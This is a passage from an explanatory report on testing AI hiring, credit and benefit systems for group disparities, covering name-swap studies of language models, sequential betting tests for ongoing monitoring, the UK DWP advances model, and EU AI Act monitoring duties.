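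In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested a different kind of model, which ranks CVs by how closely their text matches a job description. These models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of tests and female-associated names in only 11.1%. An employer therefore can't predict even the direction of its system's bias from the fact that the system uses a language model. Most of the models in these studies are also several generations old.

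### Why the job context matters

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) shows that a simplified test can miss bias that appears in more realistic use. Earlier experiments had suggested that an instruction not to discriminate was enough to remove bias. Karvonen and Marks added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups, even when the models were told not to discriminate. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

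Removing names did not eliminate the bias, because the models could infer group membership from details such as the applicant's college. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias, so an auditor who read only the explanations would have missed it. The researchers reduced the differences to less than 2.5 points by altering the models' internal representations of race and gender, but this requires access that most customers of a commercial model don't have.

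Asking for the top 10% also matters for an arithmetical reason. Suppose a name lowers scores by a tenth of a standard deviation, and scores follow a bell curve.

| Share selected with name A | Share selected with name B | Gap | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 4 points | 0.92 |
| 10% | 8.4% | 1.6 points | 0.84 |
| 1% | 0.76% | 0.24 points | 0.76 |

The same effect on scores passes the four-fifths rule when the employer selects half of the applicants and fails it when the employer selects one in a hundred. A paired test should therefore use the deployment's own prompt, job description and cut-off.

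General bias benchmarks are even further from any particular use. Many test short answers, such as whether a model continues a sentence about a nurse with "he" or "she". *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared three standard measures of this kind with similar measures of longer texts that people might request: bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and exercises for people learning English. The standard measures had no significant correlation with the more realistic ones. Using them to choose the least biased model was no better than chance at finding the one that was least biased in the longer texts.

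That study covered only gender and occupation, and none of its tasks involved hiring. It is still a good reason not to accept a vendor's benchmark score as evidence about CV screening unless the vendor can show that the score predicts differences in screening decisions. The three realistic tasks can't replace a hiring test either, because a model could write balanced bedtime stories and still treat applicants unequally.

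### What a name swap leaves out

A name swap measures only the effect of the name, so it misses disparities that arise from the rest of the file. Suppose a system ignores names, so that swapping them changes no decisions, but recommends 60% of applicants with continuous careers and 20% of those with a career break. If 10% of men and 40% of women have had a break, the system recommends 56% of men and 44% of women, an impact ratio of 0.79.

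The tester could add and remove career breaks instead. This would show that a break reduces the chance of a recommendation by 40 points, but not how much it affects the gap between men and women. For that, the tester also needs to know how common breaks are among actual applicants:

40 points × (40% − 10%) = 12 points

This calculation works because, in the example, a break has the same effect for men and women. If the effect differed, or if breaks were correlated with other things the system scores, the tester would need to run the system on real applications to find the full gap.

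The two kinds of effect can have opposite signs. If a woman's name raised the chance of a recommendation by 3 points and career breaks lowered women's selection rate by 12 points, women would be 9 points behind overall, but a paired test alone would show a bias in their favour.

Some systems don't receive names, so a name swap can't reveal disparities in their decisions. The pymetrics model received applicants' game results without their names. Swapping names would have left every score unchanged, even though Bommasani and colleagues measured adverse impact among real applicants. The disparity came from differences between groups in the game results and in how the model scored them.

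In US legal terms, a name swap is therefore more useful for investigating disparate treatment than disparate impact. It can show that a sign of someone's race changes the decision, but not that the employer intended this. It is a poor test of a neutral-looking rule, such as Duke Power's diploma requirement, because that rule would reject anyone without a diploma, whatever their name.

### When these tests are enough

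A bad result can be enough to delay a launch. If applicants lose interviews when their names are changed, an employer doesn't need years of job performance data to know that something is wrong. The tests are also good for comparing versions of a model, prompt or threshold, because evaluators can run every version on the same cases.

A clean result with a narrow enough confidence interval can show only that the average effect of certain names is within a stated tolerance for a particular prompt, set of CVs and cut-off. That may be all the evidence an employer needs for a tool that only corrects spelling in job adverts, but it is not enough for a tool that decides who gets an interview.

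Before launch, the employer should also run the system on a random sample of its own recent applications, without using the results for hiring decisions, and compare selection rates between groups. This test needs no outcomes, and it would reveal the disparity from career breaks. Because it uses real files, it needs many more applicants than the paired test, and information about their groups. It doesn't measure the system's errors or recruiters' own decisions, so the employer must still measure those as earlier sections describe.

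Police could make the volunteer test more realistic by filming the volunteers with ordinary CCTV cameras and searching for them in the full database. They could also take past cases where DNA or fingerprints identified the person in the picture without help from face recognition, and repeat those searches at several thresholds. This would show how often the software finds the right person in real police pictures, and how many correct matches a higher threshold would lose in each group. These cases would not represent all searches, because police collect DNA more often for some crimes than others.

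## Repeating the measurement after launch

A system can pass every test before launch and still develop a disparity later. The differences described earlier between sites can also arise over time at one site.

### What changes at one site

When a large local employer closes, a benefit office may suddenly receive many claims from older people with redundancy payments, a group that was rare in the model's tests. The vendor may replace the model, sometimes without telling its customers. A manager may lower the threshold to give new investigators enough work.

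Staff habits change more gradually. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of older claimants with correct claims and 20% of younger ones. At launch, caseworkers catch half of these wrong flags, so the agency investigates 5% of the older group and 10% of the younger. A year later they trust the software more and catch only a tenth, so the agency investigates 9% and 18%. The gap has grown from 5 to 9 percentage points even though the model hasn't changed.

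People also respond to the system. Applicants who can afford coaching may learn what raises a CV screener's score, and people who have been through a needless check may stop claiming, as happened after US tax audits. If the agency retrains the model on its own investigations, a group it investigated heavily will account for more of the recorded overpayments.

As soon as the system makes decisions, an organisation can track selection rates by group, scores, missing fields and how often staff overrule the software. Outcomes take longer to appear, so they are incomplete for recent decisions. Suppose 2% of loans default within six months and 5% within a year, in both groups. If all of group A's loans are a year old, but half of group B's are a year old and half are six months old, the recorded default rates are 5% for A and 3.5% for B. The lender should compare loans of the same age, for example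 by counting defaults within 12 months of approval.

A change in selection rates is therefore an early warning that needs explaining, because it could come from a fault in the system or from a real change in the claims. Stable rates are only limited reassurance, because the system could be flagging the same number of people but more of the wrong ones.

### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

A conventional test has a 5% false-alarm rate only if the tester looks at the results once. Someone who tests again whenever new data arrive is more likely to get a significant result by chance. The table shows the probability of at least one false alarm when the groups' true rates are equal.

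| Number of tests | Same data, growing in equal steps | New data each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 52 | 32% | 93% |

The middle column rises more slowly because each test reuses most of the earlier data. It still approaches 100% if the testing never ends.

If an organisation knows in advance that it will test for bias exactly five times, at equal intervals, it can use a significance level of about 1.6% each time and keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%. The overall rate can exceed 5% if a complaint or a new model version prompts an extra test. A sequential test stays valid however often the tester checks the results.

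### Testing by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, give a sequential test built around an imaginary bettor who suspects that the system treats two groups differently. For selection rates, it works as follows:

1. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1.
2. Before seeing the next decision from each group, the bettor chooses a stake λ between −½ and ½. A positive stake is a bet that group A does better, and a negative one is a bet on group B.
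3. The tester records each decision as 1 if it was favourable and 0 if it was not, and updates the bettor's wealth:

   new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (decision for A − decision for B)]

4. The bettor adjusts the stake based on the results so far and bets again.
5. The tester rejects equal treatment if wealth ever reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted false-alarm rate. At 5%, that is 20.

Here are five pairs of decisions with the stake fixed at 0.2 for simplicity:

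| Pair | Group A | Group B | Multiply wealth by | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selected | Rejected | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| 2 | Selected | Selected | 1 | 1.20 |
| 3 | Rejected | Selected | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| 4 | Selected | Rejected | 1.2 | 1.15 |
| 5 | Selected | Rejected | 1.2 | 1.38 |

If the employer selects 60% of group A and 40% of group B, 100 pairs will typically include 36 wins for the bettor, 16 losses and 48 ties. The bettor's wealth is then 1.2³⁶ × 0.8¹⁶, or about 20.

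If the two groups have equal selection rates, wins and losses are equally likely and the bettor's expected wealth stays at 1. Suppose 1,000 bettors each start with 1 and stop on reaching 20. Their expected total remains 1,000 however long they play, and 50 bettors with 20 each would account for all of it. So on average no more than 50 of them, or 5%, ever reach 20. The tester can therefore check the bettor's wealth after every decision without raising the false-alarm rate.

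The method's main advantage is that the test ends early when the disparity is large and can continue accumulating evidence when it is small. It does not always need fewer cases than a conventional test. With the earlier selection rates of 50% and 45%, a single conventional test needs about 1,550 pairs for 80% power. A bettor who knew the best stake would need about 1,200 pairs on average, but a real bettor has to learn the stake along the way.

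Decisions rarely arrive in pairs with one from each group. If nine applicants from group A arrive before the next one from group B, the tester compares the one from group B with the average of the nine. With more than two groups, the tester runs several games at once and requires more wealth in each before rejecting equality. For six groups, Chugg and colleagues put the groups in a fixed order and compare each with the next, which makes five games. They reject equality if the wealth in any game reaches 100. To allow a tolerance, they subtract it from the difference in each bet and run one game for each direction, with a threshold of 40.

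### Changing populations and sampling rates

The test's null hypothesis is that the groups have equal selection rates at every moment, though those rates may change over time. If an employer freezes hiring and both groups' rates fall from 50% to 10%, the bettor gains no advantage. If a gap opens later and persists, the bettor's wealth starts to grow. A gap that opens briefly and closes again may go undetected. An alarm shows only that the groups' rates probably differed at some point, so the gap may no longer exist.

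The cases available for testing may not match the population, for instance when an agency reviews some regions more heavily than others. The tester then weights the cases as described earlier, so each claim from a region sampled at a quarter of its true share counts four times. The method also shrinks the bets so that a heavily weighted case cannot push wealth below zero. A maximum weight of 4 shrinks every bet to an eighth, so detecting bias takes longer. The weights can change over time, but the agency must give every kind of case some chance of being sampled.

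Chugg and colleagues compared betting with two ways of repeating a conventional test on data about credit defaults, US incomes and health insurance. The first tested every new batch of cases with no correction. It occasionally detected unfairness sooner than betting, but only with false-alarm rates above 50%. The second set a stricter significance level for each successive batch, which usually made it slower than betting. In another experiment, they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. Betting kept to its intended false-alarm rate, but even the corrected conventional test sometimes exceeded its 10% limit. These comparisons show the danger of repeating conventional tests, but they did not include other sequential methods.

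### Sequential tests by outside auditors

An outside auditor with a limited number of queries will want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, designed a test for this that can also find a system compliant. After each query, it calculates

Λ = log(likelihood of the data under the best-fitting gap above the tolerance / likelihood under the best-fitting gap within it)

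The auditor reports a violation if Λ reaches 2.77, which means that the data are 16 times as likely under a gap above the tolerance as under one within it. If Λ falls to −1.56, the auditor reports compliance. If neither happens before the queries run out, the result is inconclusive.

They tested it on models that predict income from census data, allowing a gap of up to 5 points between men and women and at most 4,000 queries. Each row below covers two models, with 20 runs for each.

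| True gap | Average queries | Runs with the right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 17 points in selection rates | 191–215 | 100% |
| 9 points in selection rates | 2,349–2,412 | 70–75% |
| 8 points in true positive rates | 2,492–2,751 | 20–30% |
| 1–2 points in true positive rates | 1,257–2,711 | 70–90% |

Nearly all the other runs were inconclusive, although the test wrongly reported a violation in two runs on one compliant model. A conventional test that used all 3,362 available cases was right every time in the third row, but that comparison is unfair because the same cases defined the right answer.

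Access to the model's raw scores, before their conversion to probabilities, cut the queries needed in the second row to about 700. But the auditor was then measuring a gap in scores, which can differ from the gap in decisions, and this access did not reliably help for true positive rates. Pitsiorlas and colleagues do not prove that their stopping limits guarantee particular error rates, so betting is the better choice for an organisation that needs a guaranteed false-alarm rate. Their experiments still show that an audit of a system close to its tolerance can remain inconclusive after thousands of queries.

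### A schedule for one deployment

Suppose a benefit agency receives 10,000 claims a month and its system flags about 20% of them. It could organise its checks like this:

| When | What the agency does |
|---|---|
| Before launch | Runs the system on recent claims without acting on the results, and records flag rates by group and errors in a random sample |
| Every week | Updates a betting test of flag rates, and checks the model version, threshold, missing data and staff overrides |
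| Every month | Has experts check 200 randomly chosen claims, half from each group, without seeing the system's result |
| Before any change to the model, threshold, form or staff procedure | Repeats the pre-launch test, using saved labelled claims where they still resemble current ones |
| Every year | Publishes selection and error rates with their intervals, including for combinations of attributes named in advance |

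A single conventional comparison needs about 1,100 claims from each group to detect a rise in one group's flag rate from 20% to 25%. A group that makes 300 claims a month takes about four months to reach that number, so the agency should not publish monthly comparisons for it as reliable evidence. Serious individual complaints should prompt a check whatever the group's size.

The 200 expert checks a month add up to 2,400 a year. If 10% of claims contain overpayments, that is enough to detect a gap between false positive rates of 20% and 25%. For true positive rates, a year of checks could detect only a gap of about 16 points. Detecting a 5-point gap would take nine years, and the agency would have replaced the system by then. The agency could use the cheaper labelling methods described earlier or accept that it will notice only large differences in true positive rates.

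The agency should start a new betting test with each new model version so that it can tell which version caused an alarm. Each new test adds another chance of a false alarm. If the agency expects four versions and wants no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm across all of them, it can raise the threshold from 20 to 80.

Someone outside the team that runs the system should investigate any alarm, and should have access to the case files and a deadline of perhaps two weeks. The investigator can first rule out a data fault, then look for a change in the version, threshold or staff procedure, and then compare recent claims with the baseline. The data that triggered the alarm tends to exaggerate the gap, because the test stopped when the evidence looked strongest, so the investigator should estimate the size of the gap from new cases.

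The agency also needs to decide before launch when it will stop using the system. It could suspend the flags if the interval for the gap in wrong flags lies entirely above an agreed limit, or if nobody has explained an alarm by the deadline. If a flag stops someone's payments, the agency should suspend that consequence as soon as the alarm sounds. A named official must have the power to do this without the vendor's consent.

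The agency should also measure the procedure it would fall back on, because the old one may be no safer. Amsterdam's caseworkers, for example, had disparities of their own. An earlier model version or random selection may treat people more equally.

### The UK's checks on benefit advances

Since May 2022 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine-learning model to assess requests for Universal Credit advances, which support people waiting for their first benefit payment. The model refers high-risk requests to an employee, who approves or rejects them. The campaign group Big Brother Watch reports in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that the model scored around a million people in a year.

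In 2023 UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reported that DWP was analysing the model's fairness every week, but the public has seen far fewer results. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, an assessment from February 2024, released through a freedom of information request, found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP itself first published a detailed analysis in July 2025.

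That analysis, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It reports how often the model referred each group's requests and how often employees then rejected the referred ones, both as ratios to the reference group's rates. The second measure is precision, with the employee's decision as the label.

| Group | Compared with | Referral ratio | Correct-referral ratio |
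|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

People aged 66 and over had a referral ratio of 49, but they made up only 0.1% of the data, so the 55–65 group is more informative. The model referred that group's requests 2.8 times as often, and those referrals were right much less often. As a share of all requests, wrong referrals were therefore at least 2.8 times as common in that group. By the same reasoning, they were at least 2.27 times as common for non-UK nationals. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) also concluded that the model was referring too many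 older claimants and non-UK nationals.

DWP treats two ratios as consistent, and the result as good, when both are above 1 or both are below it. This test is too weak, because couples pass it even though their referrals were only about a quarter as likely to be right as those of single claimants. Suppose the model referred 50 of every 1,000 requests from single claimants and employees rejected 20 of them, so that 30 referrals were wrong. The model would then have referred about 42 of every 1,000 requests from couples, and employees would have rejected only four, leaving 38 wrong referrals. But if employees rejected less than about a fifth of the requests referred from single claimants, couples would have had fewer wrong referrals than single claimants. DWP does not publish the rates needed to tell which group had more.

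Some of DWP's methods are good. It counted one randomly chosen request per claimant, so repeat requests could not distort the results. Employees don't see the risk rating and aren't told that the model made the referral. They also receive a random sample of low-risk requests, which DWP could use to estimate true and false positive rates for each group, but its published analysis does not include these rates.

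DWP analysed age but none of the other eight characteristics protected by UK equality law. It requires a 70% response rate before using answers to its voluntary equality questions, and the response rate among people the model referred was lower than that. The rule reduces the risk of relying on unrepresentative answers, but it leaves race, sex and disability untested. A follow-up survey of a random sample would be better than no measurement.

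DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination, because a person makes every decision and a wrongly referred request is typically delayed by one day. It still promised to retrain the model and measure the disparities again. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, states that disparities or a significant fall in performance trigger retraining, but gives no numerical limit for either. The record withholds the model version and still relies on the 2024–25 analysis, so it does not show whether retraining reduced the disparities.

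DWP defends the model as proportionate, so its benefits matter too. In a letter to MPs, DWP put the model's direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests. If 30% of referrals were correct, the model would also have sent about 16,000 legitimate requests for review. The actual number is not public.

In August 2026 the IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in the UK, closed its inquiry into possible nationality bias without further action. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (IMA, 2026) relies partly on classified information and accepts DWP's assurance that the model does not use nationality as a risk factor. A model can still produce a disparity without using nationality, and DWP's own figures show a large difference in referrals. According to the National Audit Office, DWP was developing and testing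 four more models as of October 2025, so weaknesses in this method could affect many more claimants.

### Monitoring under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, including many used for hiring, credit and public benefits, to test them before release against measures and thresholds set in advance. After release, providers will have to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. If a system keeps learning in use, the provider will also have to limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into it.

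The Act requires deployers to monitor a system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must keep the system's logs for at least six months. A lender that needs three years to learn whether a loan was repaid should keep the records needed for testing longer than that, where data protection law allows. The Act does not specify how often to test for disparities, how many cases to use or how large a gap is acceptable.

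The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and benefits. It set August 2, 2028 as the start date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Under the Act as passed in 2024, systems already in use when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

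A European standard on managing bias in AI systems, prEN 18283, may eventually supply some of the missing detail. The draft reportedly opened for public comment in October 2026, and its requirements could still change. Once the European Commission lists a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers, but following the draft does not create that presumption.
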